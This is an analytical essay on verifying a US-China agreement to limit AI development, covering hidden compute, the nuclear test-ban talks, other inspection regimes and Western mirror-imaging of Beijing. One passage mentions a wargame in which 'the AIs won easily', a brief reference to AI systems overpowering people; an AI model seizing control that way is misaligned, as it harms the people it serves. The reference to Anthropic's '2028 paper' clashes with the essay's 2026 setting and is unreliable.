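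Suppose a site runs 10,000 H100s for 30 days, or 300,000 chip-days, and its declared jobs account for 290,000. At a third of the chips' peak speed, the missing 10,000 chip-days could supply about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. That is too little for a forbidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP, but similar gaps over four months would add up to enough.

Inspectors would have to rerun the computing jobs in a data centre that both governments trusted not to leak their contents, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls "a tall order". The paper presents a secure processor, which would sit beside an AI chip and record its activity, as more promising. Engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and add it to existing chips.

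AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that governments needn't wait for such devices, because they could put American and Chinese inspectors inside the labs with read-only access to staff communications and work logs. This might catch a secret project quickly, but it would also let each government watch the other's best researchers at work. The methods available now are mostly the ones that expose the most secrets, while those designed to protect secrets need more research.

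Interviews and whistleblowers need no new technology. Baker and colleagues say their value depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal those people are and how well they lie. In China, an engineer who told American inspectors about a secret training run could face an espionage charge. Beijing would have to promise immunity and convince the engineer that it would keep the promise.

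### Could China believe what it saw in America?

If both countries are inspected to the same standard, the one with more compute can hide more. By Epoch AI's figures, the United States has bought about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022. If inspectors missed 1.5 per cent of the chips on each side, as *AI 2040* expects, the missed American chips would equal about a tenth of China's entire compute. *AI 2040* considers that too little to be decisive within a decade, but Beijing would have to believe this forecast as well as the inspectors' count.

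Small hidden sites matter most when the limit on computation is low. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) relies on one analysis suggesting that investigators could detect a secret site with 10,000 H100 equivalents, and it says that attempts at concealment need more study. At a third of peak speed, a site that size would reach Scher and colleagues' limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in three and a half days, but would take nearly a year to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Negotiators who chose the higher limit could therefore accept less intrusive inspections, but they would allow much more powerful models.

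Chinese inspectors would also have reason to distrust records from American hardware. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the serious security problems with built-in logs. Beijing is suspicious of Nvidia's H20 chip, so it would hardly accept an Nvidia log as proof that an American lab was complying. Chinese engineers would want to examine the design, which Nvidia would want to keep secret.

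Trust might also have to increase over time. Countries keep adding chips during a pause, so a secret project could reach the level where AI development was frozen sooner, leaving its rival less time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* gives a worked example in which cooperation holds only through month 18.9. The date depends on the assumptions, but inspections that satisfied Beijing in the first year might not satisfy it in the third.

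China does have one advantage, because American AI companies struggle to keep secrets. Employees resign in public, journalists publish leaks, and Congress can demand documents. Chinese intelligence could compare this information with what inspectors saw. American officials would have less to compare with the Chinese account, so they might demand more inspections in return.

### The nuclear test ban, 1994–1996

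The fullest record of how Beijing bargains over inspections comes from the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT). *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, from Stanford's research centre CISAC, calls it the first important multilateral disarmament treaty that China helped negotiate from beginning to end. Johnson's *Unfinished Business* (2009) gives a detailed history of the talks, which she followed in Geneva as a supporter of the ban.

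China kept testing nuclear weapons while it negotiated a ban on tests. On 5 October 1993 it exploded a nuclear device and promised the same day to help conclude a test-ban treaty by 1996. It carried out six more tests during the talks, which ran from January 1994 to August 1996. One came on 15 May 1995, four days after governments extended the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely. China's 45th and last acknowledged test was on 29 July 1996, and it announced a moratorium starting the next day.

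The negotiators of the nuclear test ban treaty planned a worldwide network of sensors, with inspectors visiting a country only after a suspicious event. China feared spying and interference, and wanted inspections to be a rare last resort. It proposed up to three days of consultation and three weeks of preparation, followed by a visit of up to 15 days and perhaps a second of up to 30. Each visit would need a two-thirds vote of the treaty's executive council, or 34 of 51 members. The United States wanted inspectors to arrive quickly, before evidence such as radioactive xenon disappeared.

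In May 1996 the chairman, Dutch ambassador Jaap Ramaker, proposed a simple majority of 26 votes. China's ambassador, Sha Zukang, called this a "make or break" issue and later said China would be unable to sign. He then negotiated directly with the Americans, and they settled on 30 votes, halfway between 26 and 34. The new threshold was the only substantive change to the final draft.

Washington insisted that countries be allowed to use their own satellites and other intelligence to justify an inspection. China objected that this would favour countries with the best spying equipment, and Sha accused the United States of acting as a self-appointed "world police". He had a recent grievance from 1993, when Washington accused a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, but a search in a Saudi port found none. China eventually accepted a text that allows national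 data obtained in line with international law, a phrase that negotiators understood to exclude espionage.

China supported some monitoring. It proposed internationally funded satellites and about 60 ground sensors to detect the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion, which would have given countries without spy satellites more independent information. Most delegations thought the satellites too expensive. But China opposed closer monitoring of its own test site at Lop Nur. American diplomats got around that objection by arranging to move a station in Kazakhstan nearer the Chinese border, which didn't need Beijing's explicit agreement.

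China also wanted to keep the right to use nuclear explosions for civilian purposes, citing its shortage of energy and minerals. Almost every other delegation objected, since a device for blasting rock is hard to tell apart from a bomb. In June 1996 Sha accepted a temporary ban, and Canada helped find wording that both sides could sign. If a country asks, a review conference can consider allowing such explosions, but it must agree by consensus, and a separate conference must then amend the treaty, also by consensus. China therefore kept a reference to peaceful explosions in the treaty but in practice gave up the right to carry them out.

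China was the second country to sign the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, after the United States, on 24 September 1996, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Signature on Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. CISAC says China signed partly because it wanted a peaceful environment in which to develop its economy, and partly because it already had an effective nuclear force. A former Chinese negotiator wrote in China Daily (2014) that Washington also "exerted great pressure upon China".

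### A treaty without inspectors

Neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty. China had insisted that the ban take effect only when every country able to test had joined, and the final text requires ratification by 44 named countries. The US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999. Two weeks later Sha, by then head of arms control at the foreign ministry, said Chinese ratification was "only a matter of time" and that American approval would help, The Independent reported.

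As a result, nobody has been able to use the inspections that Sha bargained over. In February 2026 the United States accused China of a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, reports that the treaty's sensors recorded two tiny tremors 12 seconds apart that day. Both were far below the roughly 500 tons of TNT at which the system can detect a nuclear explosion, and the system's director said the data couldn't establish their cause. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, could neither confirm nor refute the accusation, and China called it groundless.

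China Daily's *Holding the line* (2026) presents 30 years without a nuclear test as proof of China's reliability, while an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists cites reported testing at Lop Nur as evidence that Beijing's conduct contradicts its words. Inspectors might have settled the question if they had gone to the site soon after the reported testing, but none did. China does host some of the monitoring stations for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, and the head of the CTBTO, which runs the network, has visited several of them.

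Sha's "make or break" demand ended in a compromise within weeks, so an early Chinese refusal to accept AI inspections might not be final. But inspectors enforcing a compute cap would work continuously at sites that hold companies' most valuable secrets, while test-ban inspectors would come only after a suspected explosion, to look for signs of one. China also signed the test ban after completing the tests it thought it needed, whereas a cap would stop its AI companies before they had caught up.

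Scher and colleagues' draft would at least address China's old fear of being outvoted. Its two-member executive council must approve short-notice "challenge" inspections by consensus, so either country could apparently block one at its own sites. That would make the draft easier for Beijing to sign, but leave Washington more dependent on routine visits and its own intelligence.

### Inspectors China has already let in

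Beijing has experience of inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which it ratified in 1997. International inspectors have made hundreds of visits to China, mostly to ordinary industrial plants. The convention also allows challenge inspections at short notice, with rules that let the host protect unrelated secrets. No country has requested one, so China's routine cooperation doesn't show how it would respond to an accusation.

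Nuclear safeguards are much lighter for China than for countries without nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect only civilian facilities that China has volunteered. In 2002 China became the first of the five recognised nuclear powers to bring an additional protocol into force, which gives the agency more information. But after 2017 China stopped sending the agency its voluntary annual figures on civilian plutonium, just as foreign governments were becoming more interested in its nuclear build-up.

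Under a 2004 understanding on exports, American officials also visit Chinese buyers of sensitive American goods to check that the goods are where they should be. China's commerce ministry arranges the visits. For years many checks stalled. In October 2022 Washington threatened tougher trade restrictions on companies it couldn't check, and the visits picked up. By August 2023 Washington had cleared 27 Chinese companies and removed them from its list of unverified companies.

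These visits resemble chip inspections more than the test ban does, and they suggest that Beijing will admit American officials when its companies would otherwise lose access to something they need. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes using export checks to test methods for later AI agreements. China would have less reason to cooperate now, because it has been turning away many of the American chips it could buy. Counting imported chips would also leave out the ones Huawei makes.

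### What Chinese experts propose

Chinese researchers have published little detail on how to verify an AI agreement. But in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong Ting of Tsinghua's CISS asks scientists in China, the United States and elsewhere to work out which capabilities to test and what evidence developers should provide before releasing a system. Dong wants independent checks that don't expose model weights or trade secrets. That would rule out inspectors who read everything, and favour the devices that need the most research.

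China and the United States have tried to develop verification technology together before. In the 1990s, their nuclear weapons laboratories exchanged experts and worked on ways to account for nuclear material. The programme collapsed after a US congressional committee accused China in 1999 of stealing American weapon designs, which Beijing denied. A joint project on AI monitoring devices could collapse the same way after an accusation from either side.

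### Monitoring only the United States

Some of these problems would disappear for Beijing if it monitored American AI and accepted little monitoring itself, as it does in MIRI's story about a war threat. China's data centres would stay closed, and its inspectors would learn about the world's best models. Beijing would probably sign such an agreement if it had to give up little, though it would still have to worry about hidden American chips.

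Washington would almost certainly refuse one-sided monitoring, because it would risk revealing its weaknesses and learn nothing in return. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because the access that proves compliance can also reveal weaknesses to an enemy, and an article in War on the Rocks applies their argument to AI. Governments have imposed one-sided inspections before, but on defeated countries such as Germany after 1919 and Iraq after 1991, whereas here a leading power would be accepting them from a weaker rival.

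The idea also assumes that China has too little compute to need watching. That might be true under an agreement that slows only the most advanced systems, but not under one with a low cap. China could break Scher and colleagues' limit in three and a half days with 10,000 H100s, which is only about half a per cent of the compute it had at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimate.

A more plausible arrangement would open both countries to inspection and set the number of visits in proportion to each country's compute. On Epoch AI's figures, inspectors would make about seven visits to American sites for every one to a Chinese site. If both countries received the same number of visits, American inspectors could cover a much larger share of China's data centres than Chinese inspectors could of America's, and Beijing would have good reason to object.

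## Do Western authors project American reasoning onto Beijing?

Western authors do project American reasoning onto Beijing to some extent. Two common assumptions, that Beijing treats AGI as a finish line and that it will build AGI in one national project, draw heavily on American thinking and don't fit what China has done so far. Three other assumptions may also be projections, but nobody can yet tell whether they are wrong. Some Western authors make the opposite mistake and portray China's government as so unlike any other that they largely discount ordinary evidence about it.

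### Mirror-imaging and its opposite

Intelligence analysts have worried about both errors for decades. In the CIA's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), agency veteran Richards Heuer defines mirror-imaging as filling gaps in one's knowledge by assuming the other side will act as the United States would. One of his examples is any sentence that begins "if I were running the Indian Government". He accepts that analysts sometimes have no alternative but warns them not to put much confidence in the result.

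In May 1998 India tested nuclear weapons without any warning from American intelligence. The Bharatiya Janata Party had said before that year's election that it wanted the bomb. American officials discounted this, partly because Western politicians often drop such promises once in office, and partly because they expected the threat of economic sanctions to deter a test. Heuer recounts that Admiral David Jeremiah, who reviewed the failure, blamed an "everybody-thinks-like-us mind-set". India also hid its preparations well. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* spreads the blame across analysts and policy officials throughout the government.

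The opposite error has an equally well-known case. In 1976 Team B, a panel of outside critics, reviewed the official American estimates of Soviet strategy. Its report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives*, called mirror-imaging perhaps the gravest cause of misunderstanding in those estimates. The criticism had some merit. In 1965 the estimators had assumed that Moscow wanted only enough intercontinental missiles to deter an attack, and predicted that it would have 500 to 800 by mid-1970, but it had 1,371 by then.

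Team B then overcorrected. It described Soviet leaders as preparing to fight and win a nuclear war, unrestrained by the needs of the civilian economy. Raymond Garthoff's CIA paper *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* finds that almost all of Team B's criticisms were wrong. Team B expected 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but there were 235. It forecast a relentless build-up just after Soviet leaders had slowed the growth of military spending. When American intelligence found no sign of a new Soviet method for detecting submarines, Team B treated the lack of evidence as ominous.

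Garthoff also argues that the missile forecasters projected American theory onto Moscow and ignored American behaviour, which would have given them a better forecast. They reasoned that a few hundred protected missiles were enough for deterrence, yet the United States, with the same aim, had already decided to build more than 1,000.

### A test for suspect assumptions

An assumption about China deserves suspicion if the answer to all three of these questions is yes:

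1. Does the author argue for it from American experience?
2. Does it lack Chinese evidence, such as official texts, budgets or past conduct?
3. Would it read the same if the two countries' names were exchanged?

An assumption that seems to project American reasoning onto Beijing can still be true. "Neither government wants foreign spies in its laboratories" reads the same with the countries swapped because it is true of both. But an author who relies on a suspect assumption should give some Chinese evidence for it. Readers can check for the opposite error, exaggerating how differently Beijing reasons, by asking whether anything China did could count against the claim.

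| Assumption | Where the idea comes from | Chinese evidence | Same with names exchanged? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is a finish line that Beijing is racing to cross | Silicon Valley's belief in a decisive lead | Policy puts adoption first and AGI is something to "explore" | Yes | Contradicted so far |
| China will merge its labs into a national project | Mostly the Manhattan Project | China's own bomb programme is a precedent, but the labs remain separate | Yes | Contradicted so far |
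| China's leader will wake up to what is at stake | American officials' own change of mind | Xi names loss of control but doesn't ask for a slowdown | Mostly | Unknown |
| Weakness will make Beijing want a deal | Bargaining theory | A mixed record in arms control and no AI offer to test it | Yes | Unknown |
| Beijing will trust technical verification | American arms control with Moscow | It has accepted inspections, but none this intrusive | Yes | Unknown |
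| One leader would make the final decision | How the Party works | Xi's control of the Party and the army | No | Supported |

The last row is a check on the test, which would be useless if nothing could pass it.

Aschenbrenner, MIRI's researchers, and Kokotajlo and colleagues all write of China waking up. This "awakening" is the hardest to judge, because the metaphor implies that a leader who hasn't yet adopted their view of AI is asleep. But a well-informed leader could read the same evidence and decide that putting AI into factories matters more than reaching superintelligence first.

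### Ding's seven assumptions

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who translates Chinese writing on AI, attacked Anthropic's 2028 paper about two weeks after it came out. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his newsletter, lists seven assumptions that he considers unfounded:

1. **Transformative AI will arrive within two years, so the contest will be decided by then.** Ding replies that Dario Amodei earlier gave 2026 or 2027, and that people have been calling AGI two years away since at least 2017.
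2. **New capabilities will spread almost at once.** Anthropic expects armies to field them in weeks. Ding studied more than ten earlier general-purpose technologies and found that they spread slowly. Electricity took decades to change armed forces.
3. **If China's models are close to America's, China will win on adoption.** Ding points out that Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate.
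4. **The only alternatives are democratic leadership and authoritarian leadership.** Ding considers the two industries too entangled for that. Perplexity, an American start-up, offers its subscribers a model made by Moonshot.
5. **If a Chinese lab had built a model like Anthropic's Mythos, the Party would have had first access to its hacking skills.** Ding grants this some validity, because China regulates how companies report software flaws, but he finds the rules ambiguous.
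6. **Chinese labs depend on copying American models through their outputs.** Ding worries that Anthropic's broad language about this could hurt American developers too.
7. **A close race discourages responsible behaviour.** Ding isn't convinced that a large American lead makes AI safer.

Few of these are examples of mirror-imaging. The first two are forecasts about technology, and the third and fifth portray a Chinese state that can turn any good AI model into national power with unusual ease. That portrayal is closer to Team B's mistake than to the mistake over India.

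The seventh is the most relevant to limits on AI. Ding argues that tighter chip controls will undermine the cooperation Anthropic says it wants, especially if governments come to rely on the chips themselves for verification. He allows that the controls might be worth the damage to cooperation, but wants Anthropic to acknowledge that damage.

Ding's argument is weakest on speed. One reader replied that Ding hardly considers AI that improves itself. He covers it in a few sentences about an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers spent their Fridays cleaning up bad AI-written code. Rendall and colleagues, writing later in 2026, think the early stages of self-improvement are arguably visible in the amount of AI engineering that agents now do. If so, the history of electricity is a poor guide to how fast models will improve, though it may still be a fair guide to how fast an army can retrain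 its soldiers.

In its paper, Anthropic answers one common criticism in advance by warning that the word "race" can falsely suggest a finish line. It describes a continuing contest that includes adoption and sales abroad as well as model quality. It also cites Chinese evidence, including military strategists' hopes that AI will help their forces surpass America's.

But Anthropic trusts some Chinese sources more than others. It takes executives at their word when they say that the chip shortage is hurting them, but suggests that officials and state media who call export controls futile are "likely angling to influence US policymakers". That may well be true, but executives who want to buy American chips also have a reason to exaggerate. Anthropic offers no Chinese evidence for its claim that safety talks go best when America is far ahead.

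### Graylin's misdiagnosed race

Alvin Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, argues that Washington has misunderstood the kind of competition it is in. Graylin, a fellow at the Asia Society, has spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China. He distinguishes four kinds of contest:

- a simple race to be first past a benchmark;
- an arms race, in which each side relies on secrecy and denial;
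- an innovation race with many winners;
- a platform race to get the most people using a technology.

He thinks the United States is investing in the first two while China increasingly competes in the others. He doubts that reaching AGI first would bring lasting dominance, since rivals copy quickly and America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years.

Graylin also thinks Washington is wrong to treat the contest as a prisoner's dilemma. He prefers another model from game theory, the stag hunt. Two hunters who work together can catch a stag and eat for a month. A hunter who chases hares alone eats for a week, and one who goes after the stag alone gets nothing.

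In this game each hunter does best by doing what the other does. If a month is four weeks, going for the stag is worth 4*p* weeks of food, where *p* is the chance that the other hunter joins in, and chasing hares is worth one week. So a hunter should cooperate if he thinks that chance is above 25 per cent. Talking beforehand can raise that chance, which is why Graylin puts so much weight on dialogue.

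The stag hunt model works only if no country can catch the stag alone. Aschenbrenner fears that one country could, and would then have everything. By choosing this model, Graylin assumes that no country could, which is the point they disagree on. He partly concedes this, describing the commercial contest as a repeated stag hunt and the security contest as a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

He also concedes that the Chinese state can direct its competing companies when it thinks critical interests are at stake, and that some export controls could gain time in a war.

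Graylin projects American reasoning onto Beijing too. He attributes the same motive to both countries, writing that they want to avoid catastrophe from runaway AI, but he offers little evidence from China.

### How the race story reached Washington

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing to China to 2017, when the State Council set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman warned American intelligence officers of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in government money to match it. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The idea of a Chinese national project was therefore circulating in Washington about eight years before *AI 2027* appeared.

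In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt called for more military spending on AI and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration imposed sweeping controls in October 2022. After ChatGPT came out the following month, three linked ideas became popular with officials: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever got it first would dominate permanently. Officials who accepted these ideas had a clear reason to slow China down.

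Several of Trump's advisers doubted that AGI was near, but they still spoke of a race with China and used it to argue for less regulation and more exports of American technology. Campaigners against a California bill on safety testing had already warned in 2024 that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

Transformer concludes that Americans have reduced China to a "two-dimensional mirror" for their own hopes and fears. Graham Webster, a China scholar at Stanford, told the publication that Americans treat achieving AGI as a heroic story and that he doesn't see the same "epic, messianic narrative" in most Chinese discussion.

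This history helps explain why American authors find a Chinese race to AGI so plausible, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. A claim that helps a company sell something may still be true, and other companies profit from the opposite claim. Nvidia, for instance, wants to sell chips to China and calls the export controls misguided. The stronger evidence against such a race comes from China, especially the fact that Beijing hasn't gathered the country's compute in one place.

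### Could the projections still be right?

Governments with very different political systems sometimes act alike because they are under the same pressure. By Garthoff's count, the United States added 1,060 nuclear missile launchers and bombers between 1963 and 1967, and the Soviet Union added 1,050 over the next five years. An analyst who had assumed that Moscow would copy Washington would have predicted the Soviet buildup well.

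An American forecast of an AI race could help cause one. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel forced to race if the idea of a race takes hold, and there is some sign of this. In July 2025 the White House published a plan that began by announcing a race for global dominance in AI. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said the plan had made life very hard for people in China who wanted safety guardrails.

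But this reply is a better argument for predicting an AI race than for predicting a deal to limit AI. Pressure led the United States and the Soviet Union to build similar arsenals long before it led them to similar views on inspection.

Beijing's interest in AGI could also rise quickly. Qian begins her study with a warning from Dean Ball, an American policy analyst. Ball is relieved that China's leaders don't seem gripped by AGI, but he fears that if that changes later, they will take bigger risks to catch up. Qian adds that American analysts might not notice the change, because they listen for phrases that Chinese researchers have no reason to use. She thinks either country could fail to recognise what the other was building, because each imagines AGI in terms of its own strengths.

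A third reply is that Beijing may be hiding its real aims, as governments sometimes do and as India did in 1998. But the Indian case doesn't show that public statements are worthless. The ruling party's published platform turned out to be accurate, even though Indian officials gave Washington false reassurances. American analysts had both and believed the reassurances, which fitted their expectations.

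Anyone who suspects a hidden Chinese AGI project also has to say what would prove them wrong. If they treat a lack of visible signs only as evidence of how well China keeps secrets, they are making the same argument Team B made about submarines.

### Who plays China in the games?

Heuer recommends role playing to counter mirror-imaging. He thinks it changes how people see a problem only if they act out the part in a group. But players can only draw on what they already believe about the country they represent, and Western exercises often have Americans play Beijing or leave the role unfilled.

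The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes a George Mason University exercise that compared how an American National Security Council run by people and one run by AI handled a crisis in the Taiwan Strait. The people were more aggressive than the AI early in the crisis. Americans played the China team, and the report acknowledges that mirror-imaging may have influenced one of that team's decisions. The team's eventual choice to invade Taiwan is therefore better evidence of what Americans expect from Beijing than of what Beijing would do.

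RAND, an American research institute, has no China team in its "Day After AGI" exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on one of them, Two Moonshots. All the participants play senior American officials, who receive a scenario and recommend a response. They can explore Washington's choices, but nobody can make an unexpected move on China's behalf.

The rules of a game can also determine how China behaves in it. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session of Intelligence Rising, a game about AI and geopolitics, played in Paris by 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. When the American team blocked all chip exports to China, the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of an invasion of Taiwan. That rule may be sensible, but it reflects the designers' assumptions about how Beijing would respond.

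Players of the AI Futures Project's exercise have varied which government fears AI. In one session, modelled on *AI 2040*, a competent American government feared AI enough to lead an international pause, and the humans won easily. In another, called "Optimal China", Beijing was competent and afraid while everyone else behaved as the players expected them to in real life, and the AIs won easily. Two sessions prove little, but they suggest that a frightened leadership in Beijing might not be able to bring about a pause unless Washington is also willing.

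Language models don't yet solve this problem. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared them with 107 national security experts in a fictional 2026 crisis, in which an American carrier group faced Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. The experts and models broadly agreed but differed significantly on particular actions. Both were advising the American president, so the experiment couldn't test whether a model can reproduce a Chinese leader's reasoning.

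A later version of *Human vs. Machine*, with 214 experts, came closer to that question. The researchers told the models that the players they were simulating were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths, and neither description significantly changed the decisions. If descriptions that extreme have little effect, telling a model to be Xi Jinping may not change much either. But these models were from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may follow a role better.

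More recent work simulates the adversary, though not China. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a November 2025 game in which NATO defence attachés faced an AI-run Russia in an Arctic crisis. The designers gave an off-the-shelf model a weighted list of Russian priorities, institutional influences and limits on escalation. A similar simulation of Beijing would be only as accurate as the weights in its list, which Western analysts would probably choose.

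When an AI player does something striking, it is hard to know why. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) puts AI players in charge of two invented nuclear powers with a border dispute, and concludes that nobody yet understands what makes such players escalate. If a simulated Beijing started a war, that could reflect Chinese strategy, the prompt, or the many English-language stories about China in the model's training data.

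Chinese participants would help more, because they would bring knowledge that neither American players nor a prompt can supply. But those Beijing allowed to attend might stay close to the official line.

### Chinese commentators project too

Several Chinese experts treated Amodei's September 2026 call for a slowdown as an American strategy to contain China. That reading assumes that a leading company and its government want the same thing, but Trump opposed slowing down, saying that same month that he wanted to leave AI as it was.

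Some Americans, like some people in China, take foreign warnings about AI as an attempt to make their country lose. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders appeared in Washington with two Chinese scientists to call for cooperation on AI rules. According to Transformer, the head of a lobbying group funded by Meta responded that Chinese propaganda was aimed at persuading Americans to stop building data centres.

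Some American evidence supports the Chinese suspicion. Amodei's essay also asked for tighter chip controls, and Scott Bessent has written that the real threat to AI safety is another country setting the global standard. But containment doesn't explain why American researchers keep warning about their own companies' models, which a containment strategy would be meant to protect.
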